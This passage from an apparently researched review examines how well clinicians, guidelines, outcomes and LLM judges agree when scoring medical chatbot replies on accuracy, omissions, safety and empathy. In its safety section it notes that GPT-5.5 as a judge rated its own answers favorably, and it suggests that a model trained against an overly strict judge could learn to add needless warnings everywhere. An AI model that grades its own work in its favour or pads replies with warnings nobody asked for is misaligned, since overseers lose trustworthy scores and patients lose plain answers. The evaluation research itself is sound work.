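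Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement was about the strength of a rating rather than its direction. This is partly right, but merging options raises agreement even between people who choose at random, in this case from 20% with five options to 36% after merging. The team also reports Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. For the least consistent type of item, pairs of clinicians still differed about 40% of the time on whether the verdict was favorable or whether the question applied.

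The instructions may contribute to differences between clinicians' ratings because they ask each clinician to imagine an expert's answer before scoring. Eight of the fifteen clinicians were only "somewhat confident" that they could do this. Clinicians who imagine different answers will give different ratings even if they apply the scale identically. All fifteen were investigators on the study who had trained in Australia, so a more varied group might agree less.

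Psychiatrists did considerably worse in a study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists practiced with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot conveyed its limitations. One psychiatrist gave a high rating only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist rated 332 of the 360 replies 2. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that this second psychiatrist rated 4, the first rated 163 as 2. Averaging the two ratings gives those 163 replies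 a 3, which neither psychiatrist would defend.

Jafari and colleagues argue that such disagreements reflect different clinical philosophies, and that better measurement can't resolve them. That seems too strong for this example. The two psychiatrists disagree on whether a reply should have to include a statement that it comes from an AI, which is a policy question that a developer can settle before grading starts. Both could easily agree on whether a given reply includes one.

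Some groups of clinicians agree well, including on dangerous topics. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians sorted chatbot behavior into categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm" with a reliability of about 0.77. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers graded 900 answers to questions from a German guideline on oral cancer. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for their average rating was 0.96 for accuracy and 0.74 for clarity. By contrast, *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* reports ICCs near or below zero for experts' ratings of completeness, empathy, clarity and length.

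Physicians' raw agreement ranged from 67% to 95% across the five tasks in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) and was about 75% among specialists in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). A developer therefore has to measure the human baseline on the task at hand rather than use one from another study.

### Guidelines, patients and outcomes

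If clinicians' opinions are unreliable, evaluators could check scores against clinical guidelines instead. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion could build regional biases and individual doctors' habits into the score. They propose tying rewards to specific versions of guidelines.

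The main advantage is that anyone can check the standard. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), each criterion that contains a medical claim links to a record of the document behind it. The record includes the version, the relevant passage and, where applicable, the patients it covers and the threshold. A criterion about fever in young babies could link to NICE's rule, and two graders who disagreed could look it up.

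But a guideline covers typical patients. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs who often did not take her medicines. One of her heart drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to treat the swelling was worsening her low potassium. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, produced a "guideline-directed" plan that increased the furosemide and added more drugs. Her doctor instead stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified her pills, and her heart condition and the swelling improved. Kaul and Khurshid chose this case to make their point, but a rubric built only from guidelines could well have given the worse plan a higher score.

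Moving to guidelines might also change less than its supporters expect. Kaul and Khurshid estimate that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions in HealthBench Professional already correspond to a passage in a guideline or similar source. The large studies they cite found that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Clinicians who write rubrics may therefore be describing textbook care instead of what they would do for a patient.

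Patients can judge things that a guideline doesn't cover, such as whether they understood a reply and would act on it, and they have an obvious claim to judge its empathy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), physicians rated chatbot answers for accuracy and potential harm, while lay people rated the same answers for clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness. But a patient may be satisfied with a reply that is wrong. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, lay readers were most satisfied with AI answers about cardiology, whereas clinicians gave the highest ratings for quality and empathy to those about endocrinology. The lay readers stood in for the patients who had asked the questions, which is a common shortcut in this research.

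Patients' ratings also depend on who they think wrote the reply. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. Respondents preferred AI-written replies to human ones by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but they were less satisfied when told that AI had written a reply than when told that a human had.

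Kaul and Khurshid themselves prefer health outcomes, meaning what happened to real patients after treatment. Medicine exists to improve outcomes, and they can show that clinicians and guidelines are both wrong. But AI research rarely uses them. Among 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models in a recent review, Kaul and Khurshid found only 16 reusable tests of treatment decisions that used real outcomes.

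A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice that preceded it was good. If one feverish baby in 50 had a serious infection, a chatbot could reassure every parent and the outcome would still be good 49 times out of 50. Detecting the harm would require comparing large groups, ideally in a randomized trial, but trials are slow and often exclude unusual patients. Kaul and Khurshid suggest asking models to predict the results of completed trials, which avoids the wait but tests knowledge of treatments rather than conversations with patients. They also accept that people are the final judges of empathy, social norms and ethics. Outcomes therefore can't replace human judgment on the qualities where automated scores and clinicians are most likely to differ.

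### When clinicians' verdicts are still informative

Clinicians can show that a composite score is flawed even without agreeing on every answer. They may disagree about borderline answers but agree on clearly dangerous ones, and averaging several clinicians' judgments removes some of the random error.

The evidence on bad answers is mixed. In Kaul and Khurshid's data, when one physician found a factual error, the other found one only 42% of the time. That is twice the 21% expected by chance, but far from a consensus. The criterion also counts a wrong date the same as a lethal dose, so physicians may agree much better on serious errors. GPT-4.1 passed 246 of the 451 replies in which both physicians found an error. Physicians who flagged replies at random at the same overall rate would both have flagged about 229, so the counts alone can't show how many of the 246 were real misses. Determining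 that would require asking the physicians what the errors were.

Panels clearly help. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that combining several physicians' ratings settled most labels and reduced dependence on any one physician. The gain follows a standard formula, in which r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

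reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the three psychiatrists, r was 0.269 across all qualities, so their average had a reliability of 0.525. Reaching 0.8 would take 11 psychiatrists, or 42 for boundaries, where r was 0.087. Even then, the result would depend on who was on the panel, because a panel drawn mostly from the stricter school would reliably give lower ratings.

Researchers can also keep the experts' verdicts separate. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) compares a system's agreement with each expert to the experts' agreement with one another. In its most lenient form, the measure divides the system's highest agreement with any expert by the lowest agreement between any two experts, and a result above 1 counts as a pass. This avoids inventing a consensus, but a single expert who disagrees sharply with the others makes the test much easier to pass.

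Disagreement among physicians matters more when judging a single reply than when comparing two chatbots across many. One physician's objection to a reply is weak evidence that its score is wrong. Across many replies, random disagreement moves a blinded comparison closer to a tie, so it can't explain a large, consistent preference, such as the 87.6% for Google's trained model in ResidencyRL. A bias that physicians share could explain such a preference, and adding more physicians with the same bias wouldn't reveal it.

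## Whether automated scores match clinicians on accuracy, omissions and safety

Most medical rubrics and rewards give most of their weight to accuracy, completeness and safety. These qualities depend largely on medical facts, so if automated scores match clinicians on any qualities, they should match on these.

### Omissions

An LLM judge can catch a fabricated citation by comparing the claim with its source, but an omission leaves nothing in the reply to check. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges can still tell complete answers from incomplete ones, which they define as answers that leave out information a patient needs to make a safe decision or get care in time.

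The first set of answers, MedExpert, contains 540 answers from five language models to 108 questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed what each answer omitted and rated how harmful each omission could be, and 34% of the answers had an omission rated worse than mild. The second set contains 1,281 answers that HealthBench supplies as "ideal" replies to questions from the public. GPT-4.1 checked each of these against the physicians' criteria, and an answer that met fewer than 75% of them counted as incomplete. By this standard, 77% of the "ideal" answers were incomplete, so the label is probably stricter than the judgment of a clinician who read the whole answer.

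The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra biomedical training. Each applied three rubrics: a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale for potential harm, and a checklist specific to the question. The table gives the range of AUCs across the three judges, where 0.5 is chance level:

| Rubric | MedExpert | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
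| Three-point scale | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Three-point scale, with graded examples | 0.52–0.56 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Five-point scale | 0.50–0.56 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Five-point scale, with graded examples | 0.49–0.55 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Checklist for the question | 0.50–0.51 | 0.85–0.93 (excluded) |

On MedExpert, where clinicians had listed the omissions themselves, no combination identified incomplete answers much better than guessing. If clinicians read only the answers a judge flagged, they would have to read 90–92% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, about as many as if they chose answers at random.

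DeLucia and colleagues excluded the high figures in the last row because the test was circular. GPT-4.1 had produced the HealthBench labels by applying the physicians' criteria, and the judges in this test received the same criteria. The figures therefore measure how consistently two language models apply one list, not whether a clinician would agree with the verdicts. On MedExpert, the judges had to write their own checklist, and their AUC was at chance level. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that judges can find a missing item when given the criteria, and are much worse at identifying what a clinician would consider missing.

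The result in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* fits this explanation, because its jury, which did at least as well as a single physician, was given the facts to look for. On summaries by a second system, though, the jury's kappa was only 0.02 higher than the physician's.

Some common statistics make the judges look better at detecting omissions than they were. F1, for example, combines the share of flagged answers that are really incomplete (precision) with the share of incomplete answers that the judge flags (recall). The highest F1 on HealthBench, excluding the circular test, was 0.83. A judge that called every answer incomplete would have scored 0.87, because 77% of them were. With its own checklist on MedExpert, GPT-5 Mini flagged nearly every answer as incomplete. Its recall was 1.00, but its precision was 0.34, the same as the proportion of incomplete answers in the set. Raw agreement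 can mislead in the same way. DeLucia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenBioLLM agreed with people about missing content 89% of the time, but in their own tests its AUC never exceeded 0.59.

#### Different reasons for the same verdict

Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often pointed to different omissions. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician flagged the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Of 8,725 shared verdicts of "incomplete", 24.6% had fully matching reasons, 45.2% had partly matching ones and 30.2% had entirely different ones. Flagging extra omissions didn't count against a judge as long as it also found the clinician's.

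These percentages are less certain than they look. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also classified the reasons, guided by a few examples that two of the researchers had labeled. For the HealthBench answers, the reasons attributed to clinicians presumably came from GPT-4.1's grading. If the percentages are roughly right, a chatbot trained with this judge would add the preeclampsia warning but could still omit the one about falling weights.

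When an automated judge passed an answer that the clinician considered incomplete, it had missed the omission in 49–77% of cases, depending on the rubric. Adding examples to the three-point scale lowered this share from 77.0% to 49.9%, but the share in which the judge identified the omission but rated it as minor rose by almost the same amount, 27.3 percentage points.

DeLucia and colleagues conclude that judges and clinicians apply fundamentally different standards of completeness. That may be too strong, because two clinicians might also list different omissions, and the study doesn't compare clinicians' lists with each other.

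#### Deciding in advance what is missing

If physicians decide beforehand what a good answer should recommend, a benchmark can detect omissions without asking a judge what is missing. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 29 board-certified physicians made 12,747 judgments about whether an action would help or harm the patient in a specific case. The benchmark has 100 cases from ten specialties, plus 1,000 variants of those cases written by physicians. Omitting a helpful action and recommending a harmful one both count as potential harm. The researchers also scored the option of doing nothing, so an answer that recommends no action doesn't automatically count as safe.

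A composite reward that deducts points only for dangerous statements would not account for harm caused by omissions. The cases are electronic consultations, in which a doctor asks a specialist for advice, so a system's score may not reflect how safely it would answer patients.

### Accuracy and usefulness

For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 practicing US physicians compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence in June 2026. One asked whether the antifungal drug fluconazole is safe in pregnancy. Each physician saw pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which systems had written them, and said which was better on five qualities. The 1,156 comparisons give each system a win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The main analysis covers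 physicians who saw the answers without citations:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 then judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but ranked the others differently. The study measures this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs, so the five qualities give 30 pairs in all. Assuming no ties, the reported averages imply these counts:

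| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| Jury | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

A judge that put OpenEvidence first on every quality would match the physicians on 15 pairs from that alone. If Gemini and Claude both did so, Gemini matched the physicians on only 7 of the other 15 pairs and Claude on only 4. GPT-5.5 and the jury must each have placed another system above OpenEvidence at least once. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, especially for accuracy, but the physicians ranked them last on all five qualities.

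In one respect, tau understates how well the judges agreed with the physicians, because with only four systems, one or two near-ties can change the result considerably. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, yet a judge that reversed only those two would have a tau of 0.67 instead of 1. The judges also had a short prompt and used minimal reasoning, so a more careful setup might do better.

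The physicians agreed only modestly with one another. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. The agreement of about 75% mentioned earlier counts any two ratings within one point on a five-point scale, and random ratings would reach 52%. Much of this noise averages out over hundreds of comparisons, so GPT-5.5's low position is fairly secure, but the order of Claude and Gemini on accuracy remains uncertain.

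Judges and physicians agreed most on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference for completeness was −41.4 in those comparisons and +29.2 when its answer was longer. Judges and physicians may agree because longer answers really are more complete, or because both are biased toward length.

OpenEvidence, whose product ranked first, supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, sent out the survey and paid the respondents. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% completed the evaluation. The researchers have no affiliation with the company and analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers on accuracy, though by a smaller margin than account holders (22.6 against 33.8). The researchers contrast their result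 with that of Vishwanath and colleagues, also from June 2026, in which general-purpose models did better than specialized tools. That study had 12 physician graders from a single institution and took its questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT.

The company's role casts more doubt on which system is best than on the comparison between judges and physicians, because both graded the same answers. But the questions came from doctors, and the judges were prompted to grade for a doctor, so the results may not apply to chatbots for patients.

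### Safety

Two studies from 2026 found that judges made opposite errors on safety. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built at Amazon in which a chatbot talks with a simulated patient and can book appointments, request refills and update records. A jury of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rates each conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The overall score is a weighted average of these ratings, and safety has the largest weight, 2.0 out of a total of 8.3.

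To check the jury's ratings, eight clinicians rated 75 conversations, and three of the clinicians rated safety. On average, the jury rated safety 0.95 points lower than the clinicians did. It also gave lower ratings for triage (by 0.52 points) and for whether the chatbot carried out tasks correctly (by 0.67), but slightly higher ratings for whether it dealt with the patient's request (by 0.22).

Vatanparvar and colleagues emphasize that the jury's and clinicians' safety scores were within one point of each other in 79% of conversations, and that the jury did about as well as the human baseline across the six qualities. But counting scores within one point as agreement can hide a constant difference. A jury that scored every conversation exactly one point lower than the clinicians would have 100% agreement, yet it could fail many conversations that clinicians consider adequate, because a conversation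 needs a 3 to pass. The agreement may also be somewhat inflated because the team refined the rubrics after examining where the jury and clinicians disagreed on these conversations.

The team considers strictness desirable in healthcare because a strict jury is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger. That is reasonable for screening, where a clinician can review the alarms, but nobody reviews them during training. In a reward like Doctor-R1's, where a negative safety rating cancels everything else, a judge this strict would penalize many turns that clinicians would accept, and the model might learn to add warnings everywhere.

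*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found judges that were too lenient. Afrasyab, a physician, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. A safe reply would acknowledge that information was missing, qualify its advice or ask a question. Four judges graded the replies, and two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50. The stricter clinician considered 52% of the sample appropriate, and the other considered 70% appropriate.

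| Judge | Replies judged appropriate | Difference from stricter clinician | Difference from other clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The clinicians themselves differed by 18 points, so how lenient the judges seem depends a good deal on which clinician they are compared with. Agreement among the judges was only limited evidence that a clinician would accept a reply. Of the 31 replies that all four judges approved, the stricter clinician accepted 74% and the other accepted 84%.

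The deletions complicate the result. The 50 replies answered 33 different messages, 24 of which broke off in the middle of a word. By Afrasyab's own assessment, 14 still contained enough information for an answer, and seven asked for rewriting or administrative help instead of medical advice. Leaving out these unsuitable messages made the judges look more lenient, with their average 29 points above the majority verdict of the two clinicians and Afrasyab, up from 21. But the gap was only 4 points for the 12 replies to messages that ended at a natural point. The clinicians may have expected replies to point out that a message was obviously unfinished, a problem that would rarely come up with real patients.

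The choice of judge also affected how the models ranked on safety. When GPT-5.5 graded its own answers, it rated 14% as overconfident, the second-lowest rate of the four models. The other three judges put its rate at 30%, the third-lowest. The gap was partly because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently. After an adjustment for that, it still favored its own answers by about 11 points, though the sample is too small to be sure. Possible self-preference is also a reason for caution about *PatientAgentBench*, where the two models on the jury took the top two places among the ten chatbots tested.

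#### Why the errors went in opposite directions

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 served as judges in both studies, so a difference between the judge models can't explain the opposite results. Together they were stricter than the clinicians in *PatientAgentBench*, but they were the two most lenient judges in Afrasyab's test.

The criteria are a more likely explanation. *PatientAgentBench* requires a rating of 1 for certain failures, including not offering a crisis line in a mental health emergency. The crisis-line rule accounted for almost all of the 1s that the best chatbots received for safety. A clinician who thinks the chatbot otherwise handled the emergency well may hesitate to give the lowest rating. Afrasyab's criterion instead gives credit for something the reply contains. If a reply recommends a specific dose and ends with "check with your doctor if you're unsure," a judge might count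 the ending as an acknowledgment of uncertainty. A clinician might still consider the reply overconfident because it gave a dose without knowing the patient's age.

On this explanation, judges' scores depend mainly on whether particular content is present, while clinicians also consider how much it matters in the case. That would make judges strict when a rubric penalizes missing content and lenient when it rewards content that is easy to include. It would also fit the grading errors in rubric training, where judges often gave full credit for partly met criteria. But neither study tested this, and they also differ in that one used five-point ratings of whole conversations and the other used yes/no verdicts on single replies. A direct test would have the same judges and clinicians apply both kinds of criteria to the same replies.

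### Different judges on the same answers

Automated scores also depend on which model is the judge. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five judge models apply the same eleven criteria to about 3,000 answers, written by language models and clinicians, to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Compared with six clinicians who rated the answers from 1 to 5, GPT-5 was harsher on eight criteria and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight.

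Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected rating was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent on four of the eleven criteria. The best jury was equivalent on five, and a jury that weighted all five models equally was equivalent on only one.

A margin of 0.2 points is demanding, but the test compares average ratings, not individual ones. A judge could rate good answers too low and bad ones too high and still pass. On individual answers, the average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The judges agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other. They agreed most with one another, perhaps partly because they make the same mistakes.

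Williams and colleagues found that the judges were better at noticing missing information than irrelevant information, on which every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient. But a judge can match clinicians' average rating for omissions and still flag different answers than clinicians would, which may also explain why this study is more favorable to judges on omissions than DeLucia and colleagues' study.

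Most of the judges also favored long answers more than clinicians did. For each standard deviation increase in answer length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.20 for clinicians and for GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. Claude's ratings were closest to the clinicians' overall, but a developer who chose it as a training judge for that reason would probably get longer replies than clinicians want.

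The clinicians tended to favor answers by other clinicians (odds ratio 2.65). The ratings alone can't show whether those answers were better in ways that the judges missed or whether the clinicians preferred a familiar style.

No judge or jury matched the clinicians on whether an answer could be biased against a demographic group. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect rating, while the local clinicians disagreed with one another. Researchers have also rarely tested whether judges are fair to different groups of patients. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found no such test in any of its 49 studies. In *PatientAgentBench*, nine of the ten chatbots received their lowest helpfulness ratings in conversations with transgender patients. The differences were small, at most 0.19 points for any chatbot, and without such a test of the jury,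 nobody can tell whether they come from the chatbots or the jury.

### Tuning a judge to physicians' ratings

Williams and colleagues used simple prompts and acknowledge that more detailed ones might have brought the judges closer to clinicians. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, tried to improve a judge in this way. Six physicians rated AI-written second opinions on difficult published cases from 0 to 3. An automated search then wrote extra instructions for the judge, separately for each criterion, and kept those that brought it closest to the physicians' ratings. The researchers tuned the judge on ratings from one set of 80 cases and checked it on another set of 30. The table shows how far the judge's ratings were from the physicians' in the second set, on average:

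| Criterion | Best starting prompt | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Management plan | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Clinical safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Tuning nearly halved the error for factual grounding, which is whether the opinion's claims agree with the case description. A judge can check this by comparing the two texts. For safety, the error rose slightly, and the tuned judge was still off by about one point on a scale with only four possible ratings. The reported figures appear to be averages over nine or fewer ratings per criterion, so the increase may be noise, but they show no sign of improvement on safety.

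LLM judges can match physicians closely when the categories are explicit. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians sorted AI answers to real patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories. They agreed on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.852. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, also finds that judges can approximate clinicians' ratings when the criteria concern observable properties. Harm is harder to score because clinicians disagree about the subtler cases and the datasets contain few examples of serious harm. Developers who tune a judge on such a dataset therefore have little data on the answers that are most important to catch.

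## Whether empathy can be scored automatically

Evaluators can check medical advice against a guideline or a list that physicians agreed on beforehand. Nothing comparable exists for empathy, which involves several things. Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever, and I think I made it worse by waiting." A good reply would recognize the guilt as well as the worry and respond warmly, perhaps by saying that many parents wait at first. It might also make the parent feel understood. A grader can look for recognition and warmth in the text, but feeling understood depends on the parent, who might find the reply comforting or hollow.

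### Observers and patients

In a 2023 study, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 questions that physicians had answered on a Reddit forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Clinicians then rated both sets of replies without knowing who had written them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, reports that the clinicians considered 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

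The clinicians judged how the replies read to them, and nobody asked the people who had posted the questions for their view. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, also point out that physicians who answer strangers anonymously may write differently to their own patients. The study therefore shows that clinicians saw more signs of empathy in ChatGPT's text than in physicians' forum replies, but it couldn't show that ChatGPT made anyone feel better understood or would do better than a doctor who knows the patient.

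Later studies mostly found the same advantage and have the same weakness. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024 and found that chatbots received significantly higher empathy ratings in 13 of them. The pooled advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated above a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. But every rater in the 15 studies was an observer. Only two studies used replies that clinicians had written to their own patients with access to the patients' records. Chatbots were rated 0.48 standard deviations higher than clinicians in one of these and 0.99 lower in the other. Fourteen studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single question. The one that used a validated questionnaire found a chatbot advantage of just 0.15 standard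 deviations.

Length probably explains part of the chatbots' lead. In one of the reviewed studies, medical students rated ChatGPT's full replies about breast reconstruction as more empathetic than the surgical team's, but its brief replies were not rated significantly higher. *Empathy AI in healthcare* likewise found that longer replies were rated as more compassionate.

Results are mixed when patients do the rating. The 2026 review describes a study in which 64 patients gave ChatGPT-4's answers an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70. But in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel gave chatbot and physician replies to educational questions about cancer the same median rating of 4, and the physicians' replies received more of the top ratings. Patients and clinicians can also disagree in either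 direction. In a study of questions about lupus that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, only the rheumatologists saw a clear advantage for ChatGPT-4 in Chinese, and only the patients saw a large one in English. Even these patients were rating answers to questions they hadn't asked themselves.

Ruben and colleagues tested how much a rating depends on things outside the text. They took 65 of the questions from the 2023 study and asked 1,454 people recruited online to imagine that they were the patient. Each person read one reply and was free to believe what the researchers said about its author, which was false about half the time. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

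| What participants believed | ChatGPT's reply | Physician's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A physician wrote it | 3.65 | 2.58 |
| A chatbot wrote it | 3.30 | 2.33 |

Readers rated the same words about 0.3 points higher when they thought a physician had written them. A score computed from the text alone cannot include this effect, and patients who use a chatbot normally know that they are talking to one. But the AI label lowered the ratings of both kinds of reply by about the same amount, so a text-based score could still rank replies correctly.

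### How well judges detect written empathy

The best evidence in favor of LLM judges comes from outside medicine. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication scholars who co-wrote the paper, crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered 21 questions from four empathy scales, three of which were already published.

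The median weighted kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowd and that median. The comparison slightly flatters Gemini, because a median of three experts contains less noise than one expert's rating. Even so, Gemini was much closer to the experts than the crowd was. Its agreement varied a good deal by question:

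| What the question asks about | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini did best on acts that are explicit in the text, such as asking a question that invites the person to continue. It did badly at detecting replies that dismissed someone's feelings. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has, while one crowd worker thought it validated the person's emotions. A judge that misses dismissiveness could give good empathy scores to chatbot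 replies that would hurt a patient.

For one of the scales, the people who received the replies also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of its nine questions, the crowd workers matched these recipients better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowd workers may look more alike than they are because both may rate generously. But the experts' kappa of 0.11 is very low, which suggests that experts can agree on what a text contains and still predict poorly how its reader felt. A judge that closely imitates the experts would presumably have the same problem, though that is an inference from two separate comparisons.

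### EmplifAI

Language models can misjudge emotions in medical conversations. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), from Japan, contains 4,125 short conversations between people with chronic illnesses and a supporter, such as a friend or relative. Each conversation expresses one of 28 emotions, including relief and pride as well as fear. When five language models tried to name the intended emotion, the average similarity between their answers and the correct labels was between 0.36 and 0.59 on the stricter of two measures, where 1 is an exact match.

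She and colleagues then had several models write 100 conversations each. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them on seven qualities from 1 to 5, and three crowd workers rated each conversation on the same qualities. The table gives the average scores for general empathy, and the correlation between the judge and the crowd workers for general empathy and for how well the reply fits the patient's particular emotion:

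| Model that wrote the replies | Judge's average | Crowd's average | Correlation: general empathy | Correlation: particular emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | Not computable | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek (32B) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| LLM-jp, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Swallow, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

For three of the four models, the judge and the crowd workers agreed fairly well about which replies were better. Some of that agreement may be easy to achieve, because weaker models sometimes produced conversations in the wrong format, which automatically received the lowest score.

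For GPT-o3-pro, the judge gave every reply full marks for general empathy, so a correlation can't be calculated. The 0.16 in the last column also means little, because the judge's average for that quality was 4.99. If it gave whole-number scores, it gave 99 replies a 5 and one a 4. The judge barely distinguished among GPT-o3-pro's replies, which is different from ranking them wrongly. It also scored GPT-o3-pro well above DeepSeek, whereas the crowd workers rated the two almost equally for empathy and thought DeepSeek's replies gave a slightly greater sense of security.

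The researchers read the conversations where Gemini's scores and the crowd workers' ratings differed most, and asked Gemini to explain its scores. Its stated reasons were that GPT-o3-pro's replies were polite, accurate and constructive. One reply pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it. To the researchers, the crowd workers seemed to want the supporter to acknowledge the patient's distress before trying to fix anything. But a model's explanation of its own score may not describe what produced the score. The crowd workers also weren't patients, and people may want more advice from a clinician than from a friend. Kumar and colleagues found that crowd workers rated generously, but that can't explain the gap here, since the crowd workers rated GPT-o3-pro lower than Gemini did.

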